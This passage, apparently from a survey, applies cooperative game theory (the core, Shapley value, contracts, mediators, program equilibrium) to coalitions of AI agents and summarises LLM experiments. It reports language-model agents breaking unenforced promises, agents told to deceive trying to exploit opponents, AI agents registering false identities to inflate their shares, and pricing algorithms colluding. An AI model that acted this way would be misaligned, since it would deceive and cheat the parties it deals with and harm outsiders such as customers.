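| Shapley value | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Least core | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Even the least core is far from stable here. The agents with weights 7 and 8 together receive half the reward, but they could take all of it by forming their own coalition. The experiment therefore shows that learners can reach agreements close to one standard of fairness, but it cannot show whether they find stable divisions in games that have them.

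### Language models choosing their coalitions

Language models can negotiate without any special training. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* tested six agents, two each based on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. The agents formed coalitions to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, the agents considered whether to stay in their coalitions or move, and one agent could switch. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds.

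The study ran 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods. When simply asked which coalition they preferred, the agents reached a stable partition in 41.8% of episodes. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%. A prompt that led them through each coalition's skills, expected performance and coordination costs raised it to 73.2%.

"Stable" here means that no single agent could gain by moving. The study did not test whether a group of agents could gain by leaving together, so its results do not directly show whether the outcomes were in the core. It also assumed that every coalition splits its value equally, so the agents had no payments to negotiate.

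There is a more serious problem with the values themselves. The paper scores each agent from 0 to 1 on the three skills. A coalition's value is the average of its best score in each skill, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for k members. The first GPT-4 agent has scores of 0.68, 0.73 and 0.76, so alone it earns

(0.68 + 0.73 + 0.76)/3 − 0.15 = 0.57

Its best partner is a Claude agent with a score of 0.81 for factual knowledge. Together they earn

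(0.68 + 0.81 + 0.76)/3 − 0.37 = 0.38

or 0.19 each. No other pair does better, and larger coalitions earn even less per member. Every agent earns at least 0.51 alone. By the paper's own formula, then, the only stable partition is the one where all six agents work separately.

The reported results do not fit this. There are 203 ways to partition six agents, so random assignment should produce the stable partition about 0.5% of the time, but the paper reports 28.3%. In one episode the paper describes as stable, the first GPT-4 agent joins two others because their skills complement its own. Under the formula, this move cuts its payoff from 0.57 to 0.04.

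The likely explanation is that the study judged stability by asking the agents. At the end of each episode, it asked every agent three times whether it preferred any other coalition and took the majority answer. The percentages therefore measure how often the agents said they were content, and do not show that their coalitions were stable in the game the paper defines. The better prompts may still have made the answers more consistent. Agents asked the same question repeatedly gave the same answer 64% of the time with the plain prompt and 86% with the most detailed one.

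*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports the same 73.2% and 58.4%, but for tests with 4, 8 and 16 agents. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* reports 82.3% for 4 agents, 73.2% for 6 and 64.8% for 8.

### Bargaining under majority rule and unanimity

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) checked the models' votes against payoffs the experiment had fixed in advance. A language model played three representatives, each told to get the most for its own group. One representative chose a single plan to put to a vote, and if it failed, every group received a fallback payoff.

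Ali ran 12 games with GPT-4.1, each under two message conditions. The groups' interests conflicted in every game, but exactly one plan would benefit everyone. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 proposals passed, and each of those 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited all three groups.

Ali then ran 60 simpler games under unanimity with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B. One of them had these payoffs:

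| Plan | Proposer's group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by the second group | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered by the proposer | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The second representative vetoed the offer, so everyone received the fallback. The proposer had aimed for 77 points but got 41, less than either compromise would have given it.

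The core helps to explain why the voting rule matters. Under majority rule, two groups could impose a plan on the third. The offer of 77, 33 and 71 would then be in the core even though the second group loses, because the proposer and the third group would get their highest possible payoffs and have no reason to switch. Under unanimity every group has a veto, and the core contains the two compromises but not the fallback, since all three groups would prefer either compromise to it. The agents played under unanimity and did not reach an outcome in the core.

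The failures came from the proposer's choice of offer. Qwen's representatives voted for all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed all 83 offers that would have harmed it. When the proposer could see how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of games that ended in a mutually beneficial agreement rose from 6 to 31 out of 60. A proposer choosing plans at random would have offered a mutually beneficial one about as often. Seeing the counts also meant that a proposer could succeed by picking any plan that benefited all three groups, without working out how the others would vote.

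The groups could not transfer points. If they could have, the proposer could have given the second group ten of its 77 points, and all three groups would have done better than under the fallback.

A neutral mediator could make the proposals instead. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025), agents want to write a shared document, such as a community's constitution, and each has its own ideal version. A mediator that uses language models suggests a compromise text to two coalitions, and their members vote on whether to form a new coalition around it. The process stops when one coalition contains a majority. Simulated agents converged on texts with majority support, but in the model the mediator knows every agent's ideal version. The model also has no payments to compensate a minority.

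Other experiments from 2026 cover only parts of the problem. *SCARCE* (2026) studied coding agents that competed for limited slots. Some agreed to take turns for the rest of a run, and some gave slots to a favoured agent when others had similar claims. This shows that coalitions form, but not whether their members could have done better elsewhere. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) compared several negotiating algorithms on artificial games and real climate negotiations. No algorithm did best in every case, and the results depended partly on the evaluation setup.

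*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) bears more directly on whether an agent should join a coalition. It compared pairs of language models with the same models working alone on 32 tasks. GPT-5 scored 0.932 alone, but its Shapley value in a pair with a smaller model was 0.668. The stronger model's Shapley value can fall below its solo score even when the partner helps, because two models that can each solve most of the tasks alone cannot solve twice as many together. The lower value therefore does not by itself give GPT-5 a reason to leave the pair, though it would if the scores were earnings.

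### Sharing credit inside a fixed team

Researchers also use the core and the Shapley value for teams whose membership is fixed. When several agents learn from one shared reward, the training method has to estimate how much each agent's actions contributed to it, a problem called credit assignment. Here the value function describes what each subset of the team could achieve, and each agent's share of the total value becomes its learning signal.

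Suppose a task needs agent C and either A or B. C has a veto, and the core gives it all the credit. The Shapley value gives C two thirds and A and B a sixth each. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which relates game theory to reinforcement learning, uses these numbers to show how the two concepts differ. C could play A and B off against each other in a market, but it has no need to in a fixed team, where giving A and B no credit could stop them from learning to do their part.

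If any two of the three agents can do the task, no agent has a veto and the core is empty. The Shapley value still gives each agent a third of the gains, which makes it easier to use as a training signal than the core. In other games the Shapley value is in the core, as in the same paper's warehouse game, where the agents earn 36 together and the Shapley value is (14.67, 14.67, 6.67).

*Shapley-Coop* (2025) applies the Shapley value to self-interested language-model agents. In its escape-room example, two agents have equal Shapley values, and payments based on them make cooperation worthwhile for both. In longer tasks, the agents cannot measure their contributions directly, so they estimate them and bargain over the rewards. The method assumes a fixed team, so an agent can argue for a larger share but cannot leave to join another coalition.

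## Checking whether agreements bind and gains can be transferred

An agent that accepts a division from the core still has to receive its share. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out a research agenda for cooperation among AI systems and people. It names the Shapley value as a way to divide a group's reward, but its main text does not mention the core. The paper is more useful here for its account of how agents can commit to a deal and how a cooperating group can harm those it excludes.

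### When agents can break their promises

Suppose A, B and C agree to divide their 100 as (50, 35, 15), which is in the core, and the customers pay A and B. Once C has done its work, A and B can keep C's 15. C earns nothing alone, and its only possible partners are the two that cheated it. If C expects this, it will refuse to join. A and B then earn 80 between them instead of 85, and C earns nothing instead of 15. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

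Paying C in advance only shifts the risk to whoever pays, because C could take the 15 and do no work. The agents could split the job into stages and pay after each one, which would limit how much anyone can lose at a time.

Dafoe and colleagues describe four kinds of device that can make a promise credible. For C's share, they might work like this:

- Reputation: other agents hear that A and B cheated and refuse to work with them.
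- Delegation: a trusted third party collects the 100 and pays it out.
- Contracts: a court or a computer program makes A and B pay.
- Hardware: tamper-proof equipment records that C did its work.

Contracts should be easier for AI agents than for people, because software can carry out payments automatically. Reputation may be harder to rely on. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, point out that people can start and shut down AI agents at will, so an agent may have no stable reputation to lose. Its owner may have one, but only if other agents can tell who the owner is.

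What an agent promises also matters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Dafoe and colleagues note that a promise to cooperate unconditionally does not help, because the other player will still defect. A player can solve the problem with a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does. Such conditional promises are hard to make alone, and most of those in use probably need the consent of several parties, as legal contracts do.

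### Threats need commitment too

The core also assumes that members of a group that leaves can make binding agreements with each other. A and B block an equal split of the 100 because they could earn 80 without C. But if the customers would pay A for that job and no agreement bound A to share the money, A could keep all 80. B would then do better to stay and take 33.3.

Suppose a platform enforces deals among all three agents but not side deals between two of them. No pair can then credibly threaten to leave, so any division that gives each agent at least zero is stable, even one that gives C the whole 100. Preventing smaller groups from making binding deals can therefore make more divisions stable, as long as the three-way agreement can still be enforced.

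If nobody can enforce agreements, a group's plan to leave must serve its members' own interests at every point. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, study players who can talk before they act but cannot make binding agreements. Under their definition, an agreement is stable if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that makes its members better off. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) credits Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston with an earlier, recursive definition, which tests a group's plan against further deviations by smaller groups inside it.

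Dafoe and colleagues suggest that commitments requiring several parties' consent may favour cooperation over coercion more than commitments one agent makes alone. The distinction is less clear with three or more agents, because a contract between A and B is a form of cooperation that also lets them limit C to 20 or less.

### Programs that read each other's code

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how software could make conditional promises credible. Each player submits a program that chooses its action, and each program can read the other's code. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the players might get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If both submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", each gets 2. If one player submits a different program instead, the other's program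 defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would, if written in C++, defect against its equivalent in Python. It presents programs that instead look for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. Another kind of program simulates its opponent and copies the simulated action, but with a small probability ε it cooperates without running the simulation. This prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever.

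Coalitions of three are harder because the programs' simulations of one another can multiply. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that if each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is 0.1, the average is 1.8, so the number of simulations tends to grow instead of dying out.

Language models could read code without needing a formal proof, an approach that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) develops. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models do this. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies'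 names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

Pairs of agents also wrote programs to play against each other, revising them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous program. Agents instructed to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not do much better than them. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first round and later relied more on the history of play.

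These experiments had only two players and full access to the code. A language-model agent's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that nobody can read in this way. To use the method, the agent would have to hand its decision to a short program and convince the others that this program is in control.

### Mediators and contracts

In 2006, Monderer and Tennenholtz proposed mediators that play on behalf of any agent that asks them to. They later published this work as *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). A mediator follows a fixed plan and cannot force agents to delegate to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If both have delegated, neither gains by withdrawing.

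Monderer and Tennenholtz show that mediators can also make agreements stable against groups leaving in many settings. If some agents leave, the mediator can respond on behalf of those that stay. This deters a group only if the remaining agents can affect its earnings. In the example, A and B earn 80 whatever C does, so a mediator acting for C could not deter them from leaving.

A contract can make cooperation worthwhile by changing the payoffs. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators lose 1 each and two defectors lose 2 each, while a lone defector loses nothing and its partner loses 3. Under the paper's contract, a defector pays the other player 1.5, which makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, a player loses 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If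 the other player defects, it loses 1.5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting.

In some games, one agent proposes a contract that takes effect only if all the others accept it. If the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats provably produces the highest possible total payoff. The proposer can offer the others just what they would get without a contract and keep the rest, so it gains most by making the total as large as possible.

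The proposer therefore takes the whole gain. If A, B and C would earn nothing without a contract, A could propose one that gives A all 100. That division is not in the core, because B and C could earn 40 together, but they cannot sign a separate contract under the rules. Christoffersen and colleagues also show that the guarantee can fail if more than one agent may make proposals.

Agents in this model cannot break a contract, because the contract changes their rewards directly. A real contract needs somebody to check what happened. A program could hold the 15 owed to C and release it when C delivers, but if the program cannot tell good work from bad, C could deliver something useless and still be paid.

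### Tests with language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several of these devices. They told six language models to maximise their own points in four games where each player has a reason not to cooperate. For contracts and mediators, each agent proposed a design, and the agents voted on which to use. On the scale below, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

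| Device | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 23% |
| Reputation, partners' own history only | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

In theory, any of these devices can support full cooperation between rational players, so the differences reflect how well the models used them. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to more successful models, average payoffs rose to at least 99% with repeated play, mediators and contracts.

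Wyse and colleagues looked at broken promises more directly. Two copies of the same model crossed a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move. They could promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but nothing enforced these promises. Across six models, agents failed to keep an average of 32% of their promises, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some failed because they had run out of chips, so the figures overstate deliberate cheating.

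Contracts helped when a program enforced them. On boards where each player needed the other, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract and 79% with one written as code. With a contract in ordinary language, which another model interpreted during play, both did so in 46%. The agents seem to have relied too much on these ordinary-language contracts and made fewer of the additional trades they needed.

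Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts and mediators did much better than reputation. Wyse and colleagues compared promises with and without enforcement but did not test reputation. Neither study tested the core, since Wyse and colleagues used only two players and Tewolde and colleagues did not let groups leave to make their own deals.

### What agents could pay with

Airiau sums up the assumption of transferable utility as "everything has a price".

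Agents in a simulation can transfer gains exactly, because the researcher can subtract a number from one agent's reward and add it to another's. In one game that Christoffersen and colleagues studied, slow cars hold up an ambulance. Each moment of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and each car's by only 1. The cars have no reason to make way until the ambulance can transfer some of its reward to them.

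An agent in the real world would have to pay with something such as money, computing time or data. Wyse and colleagues argue that an agent acting for somebody must put that person's interests first, so a payment's value is its value to the owner. If A, B and C work for three companies, money probably fits the assumption well. Computing time fits less well, because an extra hour may be worth a lot to an owner with a deadline and nothing to one with idle machines. Some agents may not be able to pay at all. For example, a hospital's scheduling agent might have permission to swap operating slots with another hospital but not to sell them.

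The form of payment can also affect the deal. Wyse and colleagues tested contracts on boards where only one player needed help. When players could promise each other points for reaching the goal, only one player was promised any on 39% of these boards. When they could only promise to pay for particular moves, they promised each other equal numbers of moves in 49% of cases. Payments in points make it easier for a weak player to compensate a strong one, as a stable division often requires.

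### The core without payments

If agents cannot pay one another, a coalition's total payoff does not determine what its members can get, so the agents need to know which combinations of payoffs the coalition can reach. A coalition then blocks an outcome if it can reach another that all its members strictly prefer.

Under the equal-split rule that leads A and B to shut C out, the three agents can reach these outcomes:

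| Coalitions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| AB, with C alone | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| AC, with B alone | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| BC, with A alone | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| All separate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AB gives both its members their highest possible payoff, so no other coalition can attract either of them. AB also blocks every other outcome in the table, so the core contains nothing else. C might still compensate A and B in another way, such as by taking over some of their work.

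Agents that interact repeatedly can sometimes take turns instead of paying each other. Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising and Verifying the Core in Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games*, study programs that play forever and aim to maximise their average payoff. In one example, two agents can complete a task that rewards the first or a task that rewards the second, but only if they choose the same action. If each always chooses its own task, both get nothing, and neither can improve on this alone. Together they can alternate between the tasks and earn an average of 1/4 each, so the outcome where both get nothing is not in the core. The programs need some memory to track whose turn it is.

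But the core does not require them to share fairly. Always doing the first agent's task gives that agent 1/2 and the other nothing. This is also in the core, because the first agent cannot do better. Taking turns would not help C in the equal-split example, since A and B already get their highest payoff every time they work without C.

Gutierrez and colleagues also developed methods to check whether some or all outcomes in the core meet a given requirement, such as completing both tasks repeatedly. They assume the agents can make binding agreements but do not specify how.

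### Effects on and of outsiders

The lecture notes *Outside of the traditional games* mention two reasons why AB's earnings of 80 might depend on what C does: coalitions may need the same resources or have conflicting goals. One solution is to give each coalition a separate value for every way the other agents might organise themselves. Another is to use what the coalition would earn if the outsiders did everything they could to reduce its earnings.

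Suppose C could undercut A and B's prices if they left, reducing their combined earnings from 80 to 65. If A and B expect this, they will accept an equal split, which gives them 66.7 together, so the equal split is in the core. But if undercutting would also cost C money, C might not do it, and A and B could leave and earn 80. Assuming the worst can therefore make a division look more stable than it is. Gutierrez and colleagues use this cautious assumption, since a group in their model leaves only if all its members would gain no matter what the others do.

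C could make its threat credible by giving control to a mediator that has publicly committed to undercutting A and B. This would protect C from exclusion, but C could also use the commitment to extort money from A and B. Dafoe and colleagues warn that agents can use the ability to commit to make threats as well as promises.

Cooperation can also harm people who are not players. If A and B earn part of their 80 by agreeing to keep prices high, the value function includes that money as a gain, although their customers lose it. In that case, a stable division of the 80 also makes the cartel stable. Dafoe and colleagues cite research suggesting that pricing algorithms may make collusion more likely even when firms do not communicate.

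They nevertheless propose, as a starting hypothesis, that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate usually do more good than harm. One of their arguments is that cooperation benefits participants by definition, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. That does not show which effect is larger. In the cartel example, the answer depends on how much the customers lose.

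### False identities

These calculations all assume that everyone knows who the agents are. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) points out that one person can hold several identities online. Makoto Yokoo and colleagues studied this problem for coalition games in 2005.

Suppose A and B earn 80 together and nothing apart, so the Shapley value gives each 40. A then registers two of its components as separate agents, both of which the job needs. The job now appears to need three agents, and the Shapley value gives each 26.7. A's owner collects 53.3 for the same work.

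A does not benefit from this trick in the same way under the core, because A's side can receive anything from 0 to 80 both before and after the split. But the agents still have to choose one division in that range, and a rule that gives every identity an equal share would favour A. Checking identities would help, and Dafoe and colleagues list this among the ways AI research could support reputation systems.

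The opposite problem arises when agents that look independent act together. The Owen value, which *Outside of the traditional games* also describes, adapts the Shapley value to groups that bargain as a bloc. It averages only over the orders in which the members of a bloc join one after another. If A and B form a bloc in the original example, C joins either first, adding nothing, or last, adding 20. The Owen value is (50, 40, 10), so C gets 10 instead of its Shapley value of 23.3. If A and B secretly have the same owner, C may not know why they offer it so little.
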